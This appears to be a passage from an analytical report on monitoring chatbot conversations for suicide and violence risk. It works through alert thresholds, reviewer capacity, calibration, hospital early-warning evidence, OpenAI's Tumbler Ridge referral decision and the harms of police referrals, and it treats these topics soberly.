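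Uneven arrivals also lengthen queues. A hypothetical service gets 192 flags a day, an average of eight an hour, and always has one reviewer on duty, who can clear ten an hour. If the flags follow the same daily pattern as the attempts in Bagge's study, nearly 11 an hour arrive in the afternoon and 12 in the evening. Even if the queue is empty at noon, about 16 flags would be waiting by midnight, more than an hour and a half of work. Adding a second reviewer from noon to midnight would prevent this backlog, but one added from six in the morning to noon would have little to do.

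Responders also have nights and weekends off. If a reviewer on duty at 2 a.m. can only leave a message for a therapist, the flag still waits until the therapist reads it.

### Messages, conversations, weeks or a sample

An operator must also decide how much text the monitor reads each time. No study seems to have run the same monitor on the same users in different ways, so comparing them relies mostly on reasoning.

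Reading every message as it arrives gives the shortest wait for a flag. A monitor that sees only the newest message will miss hints and codes that depend on what came before, so it may need to reread the conversation each time. Rereading a 40-message conversation after each new message means processing 820 messages in total, unless the software can reuse its earlier work. Checking after every fifth message reduces the total to 180, and checking once at the end reduces it to 40.

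Reading whole conversations gives the monitor the most context for the least computing. But a chat has no clear end, so the operator has to decide how long a silence counts as the end. If the woman in the invented case had kept writing until midnight and the monitor had waited for thirty minutes of silence, it would have started reading at 00:30, which is 80 minutes after she wrote about her daughters.

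With several weeks of history, a monitor can detect that someone has changed. Bagge's study compared each patient's last six hours with the same hours a day earlier, and found several differences that might show up in a chat. More patients had just had a painful event with another person, such as a break-up (39% against 15%), and more had been drinking (25% against 11%). Ten per cent had put their affairs in order to prepare for death, for example by writing a will or giving away possessions, compared with 1% the day before.

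These signs make poor alarms on their own. A model combining nine of them recognised 69% of the periods before an attempt and wrongly flagged 23% of the periods from the day before. At that rate, a monitor checking a user once a day for 100 days would raise about 23 false alarms. The real number might be lower, since the day before an attempt is probably worse than an ordinary day. But the researchers also had long interviews, whereas a monitor has only what the user chose to type. A history is more useful for deciding which flagged users need attention first, though using one requires storing and rereading weeks of private conversation.

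An operator can read a random sample of conversations to estimate how many people in danger the monitor misses, as the audit of Ash did with 600 conversations. The sample can't be relied on to find those people, because an operator who reads 1% of conversations will see only about 1% of the people in danger.

### False alarms from repeated looks

Each look is another chance to be wrong. If a monitor has a probability *p* of wrongly flagging a safe user at each look, and the looks are independent, then after *n* looks:

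chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1% (99.9% specificity), the chance of at least one false flag is 9.5% after 100 looks and 63% after 1,000. A user who sends 20 messages a day reaches 100 looks in five days if the monitor scores each message. A developer who reports specificity per message can therefore describe a monitor as 99.9% accurate on safe messages even though it eventually flags most regular users.

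Repeated looks at the same person are not independent. Someone who often quotes dark song lyrics may set off the monitor every day, while another user never does. False flags still average one per 1,000 looks, but they fall on fewer people.

Hospital data show both effects. Yadav, Dandu and colleagues (2024), in *Early detection of deteriorating patients in general wards*, monitored 706 patients in India with a sensor under the mattress that tracked heart rate, breathing and blood pressure. Of the patients who were discharged as normal, 42% had no alert in their last 24 hours, 30% had none in their last 48 hours, and 19% had none during their whole stay. If alerts on each day had been independent, only 18% would have had none in 48 hours (0.42 × 0.42). Part of the gap is because some patients stayed less than two days, but the same patients probably also triggered alerts repeatedly.

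Sensitivity rose from 67% over the last 24 hours to 94% over the whole stay, but much of this rise may be chance. By the end of their stay, 81% of the patients who never deteriorated had also had an alert, so an alert at some point meant little. Only 33 patients deteriorated, and some of the study's authors worked for the company that makes the sensor.

A conversation monitor whose flags count for a long time has the same problem. If the operator counts a success whenever someone who attempted suicide had been flagged at any time in the previous year, frequent false alarms will make the monitor look good.

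### Waiting for a second sign and pausing after an alert

A *persistence rule* holds back an alert until the sign has lasted for some time or appeared more than once. Yadav's system used the median heart rate over ten minutes, so a single odd reading could not set it off. In the simplest version for a chat, the monitor sends an alert only if a user scores above the threshold at two looks in a row. This reduces false alarms, but by less than the drop from one in 1,000 looks to one in a million that would follow if they were independent. It also delays each true flag by one look.

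A *snooze* is a pause after an alert, like Duke's six-hour one.

*Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System* (Lakshman, Gopal and Khurdi, 2025) applied three sets of rules to the same vital signs from 905 ward patients at another Indian hospital. The first raised an alert whenever a reading crossed a limit. The second, which the hospital used, required the abnormal reading to persist and then paused alerts for three hours unless the patient got worse. At the most dangerous level, it repeated the alert every ten minutes instead of pausing. The third calculated a combined score every four to six hours, as nurses had done by hand. The table covers each patient's last 24 hours before intensive care or discharge.

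| | Any abnormal reading | Persistence and pauses | Score every few hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per stable patient | 69 | 14 | 0.3 |
| Stable patients with an alert | 863 of 867 | 664 of 867 | 162 of 867 |
| Deteriorating patients with an alert | 38 of 38 | 37 of 38 | 18 of 38 |
| Average time from first alert to intensive care | 20 hours | 19 hours | 11 hours |

Persistence and pauses removed 80% of the alerts about stable patients and missed only one more deteriorating patient. The number of patients with a false alarm fell by only 23%. Pauses mostly prevent repeat alerts about the same patient. A conversation monitor with the same rules would send reviewers far fewer flags, but they would still have to open the conversations of many people who were safe.

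The long warning times in the first two columns are misleading, because an alarm that goes off 69 times a day for a stable patient will nearly always go off early in any 24-hour period, whether or not anything is wrong. The third column differs in its test as well as its timing. Its score combines several vital signs and needs a total of at least 4, and this stricter test caused some of the drop in both false alarms and detections. Because the researchers applied the rules to old records, the study cannot show which rules would have led nurses to act.

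Waiting for a warning sign to persist before raising an alert is riskier in a chat than on a hospital ward. A failing patient's oxygen level usually stays low until someone treats it, but a person in a chat may write "I've written the letters" once and log off. An operator could require a second sign before flagging vague remarks about hopelessness, and send explicit statements straight to a reviewer.

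### Has more frequent checking helped hospital patients?

Hospitals already check patients more often when their early warning scores are higher. Under NEWS2, the current version of the British score, staff check a patient who scores 0 at least every 12 hours and one who scores 5 or 6 at least every hour, and they monitor continuously at 7 or more. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes the American version for veterans' hospitals, where staff check a patient who scores 5 or 6 every two hours for the next six hours and call the rapid response team at 7 or more.

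The same idea would save a chat service a lot of computing. Suppose a monitor checks 99% of users twice a day and the 1% with a recent flag every five minutes. That averages about five checks per user per day, a fifth of what checking everyone hourly would require.

A schedule based on the last score can be too slow for someone who scored low and then deteriorates. Gazmuri and colleagues examined 182 calls to their own hospital's response team, which staff can summon for any one of 14 warning signs. By the researchers' count, 87% of these patients would have scored 4 or less on the veterans' scale, too low for extra checks, yet two-thirds of all 182 moved to a higher level of care. The researchers seem to have counted points only for the sign that prompted the call, which would make the scores too low. But Bryan's study raises the same concern about suicide. Of the 30 people whose crises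 developed within a day, only 11 had screened positive for suicide risk when they joined. A schedule based on that screening would have put the other 19 in the slow group.

Wards usually check vital signs every four to eight hours, according to *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, the protocol for a trial of wearable sensors. If a patient's signs become abnormal four hours before a cardiac arrest, a nurse who comes every eight hours has an even chance of checking them in that time. Continuous monitoring avoids this problem, and the question is whether patients do better with it.

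The best evidence is *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring*, a randomised trial of patients recovering from surgery. When nurses received alerts from continuous monitors, patients spent less time with low oxygen levels, probably because the nurses gave them extra oxygen. The other vital signs improved too, but not by a statistically significant amount. The trial was too small to show whether patients had fewer complications.

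Evidence on deaths is weaker. *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards* cites a comparison of surgical patients in which those monitored continuously were less likely to die or go to intensive care. The researchers matched similar patients instead of assigning monitors at random, so the groups may have differed in ways the records did not capture. Gazmuri and colleagues also cite a 2021 Cochrane review, which concluded that early warning and rapid response systems may make little or no difference to hospital deaths. The review predates the SCREEN and CONCERN trials and did not isolate the effect of how often staff checked patients.

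There is also no sign that Kaiser gained much by moving from scores every six hours to hourly scores, though it changed other things at the same time.

Frequent checking has so far clearly improved detection and shortened one kind of abnormality, but its effect on survival remains unproven. A conversation monitor has less to gain in detection from frequent checks, because a chat user's messages stay in the log. A patient's pulse, by contrast, can't be recovered later if nobody records it while the nurse is away. A monitor that looks only once a day will still find a cry for help from the previous evening, but the user will have waited overnight for a response.

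## Where should the threshold for each response sit?

Each response needs its own threshold, because sending police officers by mistake can do lasting damage, while showing a helpline banner by mistake is a small annoyance. If the monitor's scores are true probabilities, a short formula can turn a judgement about these harms into a threshold. For human review, though, the number of flags that staff can read often determines the threshold instead.

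### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that missing someone at risk costs *R* times as much as a false alarm, and count one false alarm as a cost of 1. If a conversation has a probability *p* of involving risk, flagging it costs 1 − *p* on average, and leaving it alone costs *p* × *R*. Flagging is the cheaper choice when *pR* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to:

*p* > 1 / (1 + *R*)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm (*R* = 20), the operator should flag any conversation with a risk above 1/21, or 4.8%. The threshold is 50% if a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, and about 1% if it is a hundred times as bad.

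Cerebral's clinicians and managers settled on treating a missed crisis as 20 times as bad as a false alert. The formula turns that ratio into a threshold of about 5%, but CMD-1 flagged messages with scores as low as 1%. Its developers had instead chosen the threshold with the lowest weighted total of missed crises and false alerts on labelled messages. The gap suggests that CMD-1's scores were too low, so that a message scored at 1% really had about a 5% chance of being a crisis. The gap could also be due to chance, because if few messages scored between 1% and 5%, the weighted total would have been nearly the same anywhere in that range.

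A miss should count only for the harm that a response would have prevented. If responders can help a fraction *h* of the people they hear about, the threshold becomes 1 / (1 + *hR*). In the second Sona group, clinicians reached 42% of the people they tried to contact. If they helped everyone they reached and nobody else, a ratio of 20 would shrink to 8.4 and the threshold would rise to 10.6%. A service whose responders seldom reach people therefore has a reason to send them fewer alerts, but collecting working phone numbers would be a better solution.

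### When the score is not a probability

The formula works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 5% of the conversations with a score of 5% involve risk. Many monitors are not calibrated for the service that runs them. A developer may train a monitor on texts half of which involve risk, because a realistic sample would contain very few risky texts. On a chatbot where 0.15% of conversations involve risk, that monitor's scores will be far too high.

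The correction uses odds, which are *p* / (1 − *p*):

true odds = odds from the score × (odds of risk on the service / odds of risk in the training texts)

A score of 4.8% has odds of 0.05. Multiplying those odds by 0.0015 gives a true risk of about 1 in 13,000. An operator who flagged every conversation above that score would be acting as if one miss were as bad as 13,000 false alarms. To flag at a true risk of 4.8%, the operator would need a cut-off score of about 97%.

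The suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt's neurology clinics triggered an alert at an estimated risk of 2%, which is the right threshold for a ratio of 49 if the estimates are accurate. But the model probably overstated the risk there. If it did so tenfold, alerts began at a true risk of about 0.2%, and the clinics were unintentionally using a ratio of about 500.

Scores can also be accurate on average but still wrong for some users. A monitor might overestimate the risk for users who joke about death and underestimate the risk for those who only hint at it. A single threshold then gives the second group less protection, even though the operator meant to treat everyone alike.

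An operator can check calibration by having clinicians read a random sample of conversations with similar scores. If the scores are calibrated, clinicians who read 400 conversations scored at about 5% should find risk in about 20. Finding exactly 20 would put the true share between roughly 3% and 8%. The operator would need to repeat the check after changing the model, or when a different group of people starts using the service.

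### When staff cannot read that many flags

Capacity gives a second way to set the threshold:

daily budget of flags = reviewers' hours × 60 / minutes per case

One reviewer on duty around the clock, taking six minutes per case, can read 240 flags a day. But queues get very long when reviewers have no spare time, so a sensible budget is about 80% of that, or 192.

In the invented service below, people have 100,000 conversations a day, of which 150 involve risk. The scores are calibrated, and *R* is 20.

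| Risk according to the monitor | Conversations | Truly at risk | Hours to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 72 | 54 | 7.2 |
| 20% to 50% | 120 | 36 | 12 |
| 10% to 20% | 150 | 21 | 15 |
| 4.8% to 10% | 258 | 18 | 25.8 |
| Below 4.8% | 99,400 | 21 | |

The 4.8% threshold from the cost formula produces 600 flags a day, three times the budget. Keeping that threshold without adding staff would be the worst option. A reviewer working without a pause could read only 240 flags, leaving 360 unread. If the reviewer opened flags in no particular order, those 240 would include about 52 of the 129 flagged people who were truly at risk. Reading only the 192 conversations with the highest scores would find 90.

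The operator could hire more reviewers. Reading all 600 flags with the same spare time would take 75 hours of staffing a day, 51 more than the service has. Reviewers would find another 39 people a day, with about 78 minutes of added staff time for each. The added time would actually be somewhat less, since a larger team can stay busier without longer waits.

Raising the threshold to 20% brings the flags within the budget without adding staff, but misses those 39 people. It also lowers *R* to 4, because a 20% threshold is right only if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. Managers who had agreed on an *R* of 20 should know about this change. Sorting the queue by score has the same effect, but lets the reviewer work further down the list on a quiet day. The operator still has to decide what to do about flags that nobody opens, for example by sending those users a message with a helpline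 number.

A better monitor would help, but it would have to remove 408 of the 471 false flags to keep all 129 true ones within the budget.

The last option is to add a cheaper first reader, either a person with less training or a large language model, to decide quickly which flags need a full review. Suppose a person spends one minute on each flag and passes on 95% of the true ones and 15% of the false ones. The reviewer then gets about 193 flags, almost exactly the budget, and 123 of them are true. With the same allowance for spare time, the first reader needs 12.5 hours a day and finds 33 more people than the higher threshold does, which is about 23 minutes of first-reader time per additional person. In this example, a first reader is a much better use of time than more reviewers. That result depends heavily on the invented 95%, because a person reading for one minute can easily dismiss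 people who hint at suicide.

A threshold based on capacity has one technical advantage, which is that the scores only have to rank conversations correctly and don't need to be calibrated. Its drawback is that it depends on the staffing budget, so an operator that cuts its reviewers' hours also decides, perhaps without noticing, to miss more people.

### Flags per true case

The number of *flags per true case*, which is 1 divided by the positive predictive value, is a convenient measure of a reviewer's workload. CMD-1, with 66% of its flags correct, had 1.5 flags per true case. The Kaiser nurse's estimate that 20% of alerts were real works out to five flags per true case.

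Edelson and colleagues compared six hospital scores and reported figures for two thresholds per score. The table shows three of the scores, counting each hospital stay once.

| Score | Threshold | Stays flagged | Share of deteriorating patients flagged | Stays flagged per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 97 | 46,682 | 76% | 3.7 |
| eCART | 94 | 73,761 | 84% | 5.3 |
| National Early Warning Score | 7 | 51,491 | 67% | 4.6 |
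| National Early Warning Score | 5 | 115,301 | 84% | 8.2 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 54 | 37,996 | 54% | 4.2 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 41 | 121,471 | 82% | 8.9 |

The figures depend on what counts as a flag. If every high reading counts separately, and is correct only if the patient deteriorates within 24 hours, the six scores produce 4 to 16 flags per true case. Vendors of conversation monitors could make their product look better by choosing whether to count flags by message, conversation or user.

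The average number of flags per true case can mislead an operator who is considering a lower threshold. Lowering the National Early Warning Score threshold from 7 to 5 raises that average only from 4.6 to 8.2, but it flags 63,810 more stays to catch 2,817 more deteriorating patients, or about 23 extra flags for each extra patient caught. The additional stays had a 4.4% chance of deterioration. A hospital with a ratio of 20 should act only when that chance is above 4.8%, so it would narrowly prefer to stay at 7.

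### A threshold for each response

A false alarm does more harm with each step from showing a banner to calling the emergency services, so the thresholds should rise too. The ratios in this table are invented.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | *R* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | A moment's annoyance | 200 | 0.5% |
| Human review | Staff time, and a stranger reads a private conversation | 20 | 4.8% |
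| Call to a relative | The user's secret, and perhaps their trust | 3 | 25% |
| Emergency services | Strangers at the door, possibly armed | 1 | 50% |

At each step, *R* should count only the harm that this step would prevent and earlier steps would not. The ratio for emergency services is therefore low, although a death is worse than an unnecessary visit. An ambulance adds little for someone whose sister is already on her way. If the sister does not answer, the ambulance becomes far more valuable and the threshold for sending it should fall, even though nobody has learned anything new about the user.

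A monitor's score alone is rarely enough to justify the later steps. Suppose a flagged conversation has a 5% risk, and the reviewer recognises 90% of real cases and clears 90% of safe ones. If the reviewer is worried, the risk rises to 32%, which is enough to call a relative in this scheme but not to send an ambulance. Talking to the user may settle the question. Services can therefore start with a low threshold without alarming many families, provided each step adds new information before the next. A reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the monitor adds less information than this calculation suggests.

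### Clinical risk levels and proposed standards

Clinicians usually sort people by what they are thinking and doing, not by a percentage. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), describes a range from self-harm without any wish to die, through wishing to be dead, to active thoughts of suicide, planning, intent, preparation and an attempt. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used set of questions, gives clinicians common terms for these levels.

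Such levels show how severe the risk is as well as how likely, which a single score can't do. A score of 60% may mean that the user is very probably having passive thoughts of death, or that they have probably started preparing. The first calls for a conversation and the second for someone to act that night. Levels also have to be up to date, since people can move towards a crisis and back within one conversation.

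Saltz and Leibowicz report that some in the field doubt clinicians should assign risk levels at all. People labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, and people labelled high-risk may no longer be in distress but suffer from the treatment the label brings. The primer quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. An operator has to define the outcome and the period before a threshold means anything. Even Litman's high-risk group would fall below the 4.8% threshold if risk meant death within two years, while plenty of conversations would pass 50% if it meant suicidal thoughts that a clinician would recognise in the text.

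No agreed standard connects these levels to what a chatbot company should do. The primer grew out of a March 2026 workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people who had been suicidal. It lists when to escalate to human support as one of the points on which the industry had not agreed. Most of the large companies offered crisis resources, but few documented clearly how they detected a crisis. As far as Saltz and Leibowicz knew, none passed suicide or self-harm cases to the police or directly to a human helper. OpenAI launched Trusted Contact two months after the workshop, so companies have been adding responses before agreeing on when to use them.

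The primer also warns against treating a helpline number as sufficient. It cites research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a *warm handoff*, where one helper personally connects the patient to the next, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. Showing a banner is therefore no reason for an operator to skip the human review.

Lawmakers have not defined the threshold any more precisely. Connecticut's law will require chatbot operators to follow "clinical best practices and expertise", and Oregon's covers a user's intent to self-harm as well as what they express, according to Hanson.

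OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out separate escalation steps for violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a rule violation that leads to a ban, or send the case for deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. These steps specify who looks at a case next, whereas the clinical levels describe the person's state. A service needs both, because a reviewer who sees signs of preparation should be able to skip a step.

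### The Tumbler Ridge referral decision

The threshold for referring a case to the police is the hardest to set, because a needless visit can harm an innocent person and a missed attack can kill people who never used the chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might tell the police about threats to others, though not about self-harm cases.

The company had faced such a decision two months earlier. Its monitoring tools flagged ChatGPT conversations in which the future Tumbler Ridge shooter described gun violence, and staff debated whether to contact the Canadian police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). Edelson, a law firm that has called on the company to disclose what it knew, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that roughly a dozen employees were involved, that some wanted to contact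 the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it.

OpenAI banned the account. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted police after the attack of 10 February 2026 (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

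"Credible and imminent" combines two thresholds, one for how likely an attack is and one for how soon it might come. The attack came eight months after the ban, and nobody has shown that the shooter was already planning it in June. Requiring imminence excludes early warnings, which leave the most time to act. The requirement makes sense for sending armed officers tonight, but much less for asking a local officer to make enquiries next week.

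O'Leary disclosed that the shooter kept using ChatGPT through a second account after the ban. OpenAI had a system to catch banned users who return, but found the second account only after her name became public. A ban can therefore leave the operator worse informed, because it removes the account that worried reviewers and the person may continue under another name.

OpenAI has since said in court, in defence of ChatGPT's behaviour, that the chatbot refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). A monitor could use refusals as an inexpensive signal, counting them over weeks and sending an account to a reviewer when the total is unusual. The number of refusals before the ban is not public, so it is unclear whether such a count would have changed the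 decision in June.

### What the company and governments changed

O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026 describes looser criteria for referral. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to see a possible imminent risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use for violence.

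OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months" before the letter, which suggests the work started before the attack. If the new criteria were in force before the attack, applying them to accounts OpenAI had already banned might have flagged this one again. Any operator that lowers a threshold should recheck its old cases against the new one, starting with the most serious.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, or about 15 a week. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. One case the company linked to involved a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's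 Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and then went home with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators had less context than OpenAI's reviewers.

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. Their case relies on a duty to warn the police, which no court has ever applied to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). On 7 December OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It argued that it has no duty like the one a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, Bot Mutiny reports. The company is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the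 shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and would bring in crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The founder of a Canadian AI safety group told the news agency that the bill's effectiveness would depend on the details. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

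### Should companies refer more people to the police?

The argument for a lower threshold starts from the scale of the harm. If one missed attack is as bad as 1,000 needless police enquiries, then under the formula OpenAI should refer any user with at least a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack. People planning violence may never type the target or the date, so a company that waits for such details will miss many of them. The police may also know things the company doesn't, such as an earlier complaint or a gun licence, and a referral that looks weak on its own could reveal a threat when combined with that information.

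One argument for a higher threshold is that even a low error rate would produce many unfounded reports, because ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users. If OpenAI wrongly referred one in a million of them each week, police would receive 900 unfounded reports, about 60 times the present weekly number of referrals. Many people write violent fiction or vent their anger without meaning any harm. According to the law firm's account, OpenAI has argued that too many referrals could distress young people when officers turn up unannounced. Users who fear a visit may also stop confiding in the chatbot.

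Police officers can also tire of alerts, so sending more weak referrals could be counterproductive. If officers properly followed up only one referral in ten, the ratio of 1,000 would fall to 100 and the right threshold would rise from 0.1% to about 1%.

In both arguments, a referral is a single response, but the police can act on a referral in many ways. An officer can check a name against existing records without visiting anyone, or talk to a school, and neither carries the risks of an armed visit at night. Setting a lower threshold for this kind of enquiry and a much higher one for an emergency call would address much of both arguments. This would work only if the police kept the two separate, which a company cannot make them do.

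The June 2025 decision is hard to judge without knowing how many other accounts looked just as worrying. OpenAI could easily have reported them all if there were only ten, and in that case its threshold was too high. Reporting 50,000 would have overwhelmed the police, so reviewers would have needed some further sign to pick out this one. OpenAI has not published the number. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including referral counts by country. The most useful figure would be the total number of referrals divided by the number the police judged to be real threats, which is the police's equivalent of flags per true case.

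## What harm can a flag do?

A flag can lead to a police visit that frightens or injures someone, or to a message to a relative who makes things worse. People who know this may stop writing about suicide. Most of the evidence comes from crisis lines, therapy and schools, because few researchers have studied what happens to chatbot users after a flag. The harm depends mainly on how people respond to the flag, so operators can prevent much of it. But each safeguard leaves some people in danger without help.

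### Police visits

American crisis lines sometimes send emergency services to callers without their consent, a practice called *active rescue*. Under the national lifeline's rule, as described in Vera Institute's *Learning from Grassroots Responses*, staff should choose the least invasive option, but they must start an active rescue if a caller remains at imminent risk and cannot or will not act to stay safe.

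The lifeline, now called 988, warns that any police involvement carries risks, because officers are armed and some encounters end in injury or death (988 Lifeline, 2024). It adds that Black and Indigenous people, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people face discrimination and other harm in these encounters.

Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reports on a survey of people who use hotlines. Twenty of 43 respondents named police intervention or violence as a risk of calling. They described people losing jobs, being outed to neighbours and having unwanted contact with abusive relatives after a visit. Several had been through an active rescue, and all of those who had found it unhelpful.

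That survey shows that the harm is real but not how common it is, because 43 is a small number and people with bad experiences have more reason to answer. Accounts in *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care* are more mixed. People who had entered crisis care involuntarily described police officers who ranged from hostile to kind. One participant said officers had beaten and handcuffed them on some occasions, but that on another, two officers had spoken to them "like a person". Most participants had good experiences with ambulance crews.

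The case for active rescue is that some people would die without it. Within the hour, emergency services found the Crisis Text Line texter who had taken an overdose. Trans Lifeline, a crisis line run for trans people, never sends help without the caller's consent. It argues in *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* that the risks of a visit are much more severe for trans callers. Its policy protects callers from an unwanted visit, but someone who refuses help and would later have been glad of it could die.

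A report to the police is easier to defend when someone else is in danger. *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, describes a financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT that he would wait outside his ex-girlfriend's gym with flowers, and shoot her and himself if she refused to take him back. OpenAI reported him, and he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes another Florida case, in which a woman faces a felony charge after Anthropic reported her conversations with Claude.

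Neither case shows how often such reports are right. Journalists hear about the ones that lead to an arrest but seldom cover false alarms, such as a visit to someone who was writing a thriller.

### Do people say less when someone may be told?

No one seems to have directly tested whether chatbot users write less about suicide when they know a person may read it. The closest experiments and surveys concern soldiers, teenagers and therapy clients.

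American soldiers at a health check after deployment reported suicidal thoughts at very different rates depending on who would see their answers. The rate was 5.1% on an anonymous questionnaire, 3.0% on a questionnaire linked to the health check and 0.9% in the check itself, according to *Under Reporting of Suicide Ideation in US Army Population Screening*. If the anonymous answers were accurate, the official check missed more than four out of five soldiers with suicidal thoughts.

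A study of 789 National Guard members, *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015), found a smaller gap. Current suicidal thoughts were reported by 9.4% on a form that could not lead to a referral and 6.0% on a form that could. Of those who said yes on the form that could lead to a referral, 39% said no on the other, so fear does not explain every inconsistent answer. Soldiers may also worry about their careers, which chatbot users have less reason to do.

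*Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had been in treatment and had a history of self-injury or suicidal thoughts. Their most common reason for hiding this from a doctor or therapist was fear that a parent would find out. Teenagers whose therapist had told a parent without involving them in the decision thought they were less likely to confide again. The survey cannot show that the therapist's disclosure caused this, since therapists may be quickest to call the parents of teenagers who were already in conflict with their parents.

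*Truth and consequences*, an older study by Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues (2003), did vary what teenagers were told. Teenagers reported fewer suicidal thoughts when the consent form warned that parents or professionals might hear of them. Fox and colleagues describe these teenagers as 7% less likely to report such thoughts. The effect is small if that is a relative change but large if it means seven percentage points, because only a minority of teenagers report suicidal thoughts.

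Some people stay silent because they are mistaken about what will happen if they speak. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), 66 people who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist explained why. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences, mostly being sent to hospital against their will, which some expected even for mild thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if something reduced that threat. An operator that explains exactly what does and doesn't trigger a call might therefore deter fewer people from disclosing suicidal thoughts than one that says only that it "may share information".

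The best evidence on chatbot users comes from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About one in five (21.3%) had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent had a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have nobody to look after him if the respondent were admitted to hospital. A monitor that can alert a person exposes these users to the danger they were trying to avoid.

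The participants also ranked six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. They were divided on immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. To compare groups, the researchers subtracted the average rank of the three replies that offered crisis resources or a human from the average rank of the three that continued the conversation. The difference was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, a clear preference for resources or a human. Among those with two or more signs of high risk it was +0.07, or almost no preference, so as a group they were less keen on being handed over but not opposed to it.

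Fear of consequences can also affect what people tell a responder. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* mentions a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them by phone less than 24 hours later. Some may have been telling the truth both times, since intense thoughts often pass within hours. Either way, a responder who hears "I'm fine" shouldn't conclude that the flag was wrong.

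### Is the silence worth it?

The strongest reply is that a disclosure nobody reads brings no human help. Sophie Rottenberg wrote to ChatGPT about suicide for months, and the people who loved her did not know.

Suppose 100 people at risk would write openly to a chatbot with no monitor. If learning about a monitor silenced 36 of them, the same proportional drop as among the National Guard members, 64 would still write. If the monitor flagged all 64 and responders reached 42% of them, as in the second Sona group, 27 people would talk to a human, compared with none without the monitor. But the 36 who were silenced would lose whatever good the chatbot's reply might have done, and nobody knows how much that is.

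The tradeoff is much worse when few users have named a trusted contact. If only one in ten had, 36 people might fall silent so that about six could have a friend notified. Fewer might fall silent in practice, because users who have named nobody know that no friend will be told. But they may still dislike having a reviewer read their messages.

Companies can also cut off disclosures themselves. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That may stop ChatGPT from feeding an obsession, but the person may move to another chatbot whose operator alerts nobody.

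### When the recipient is part of the problem

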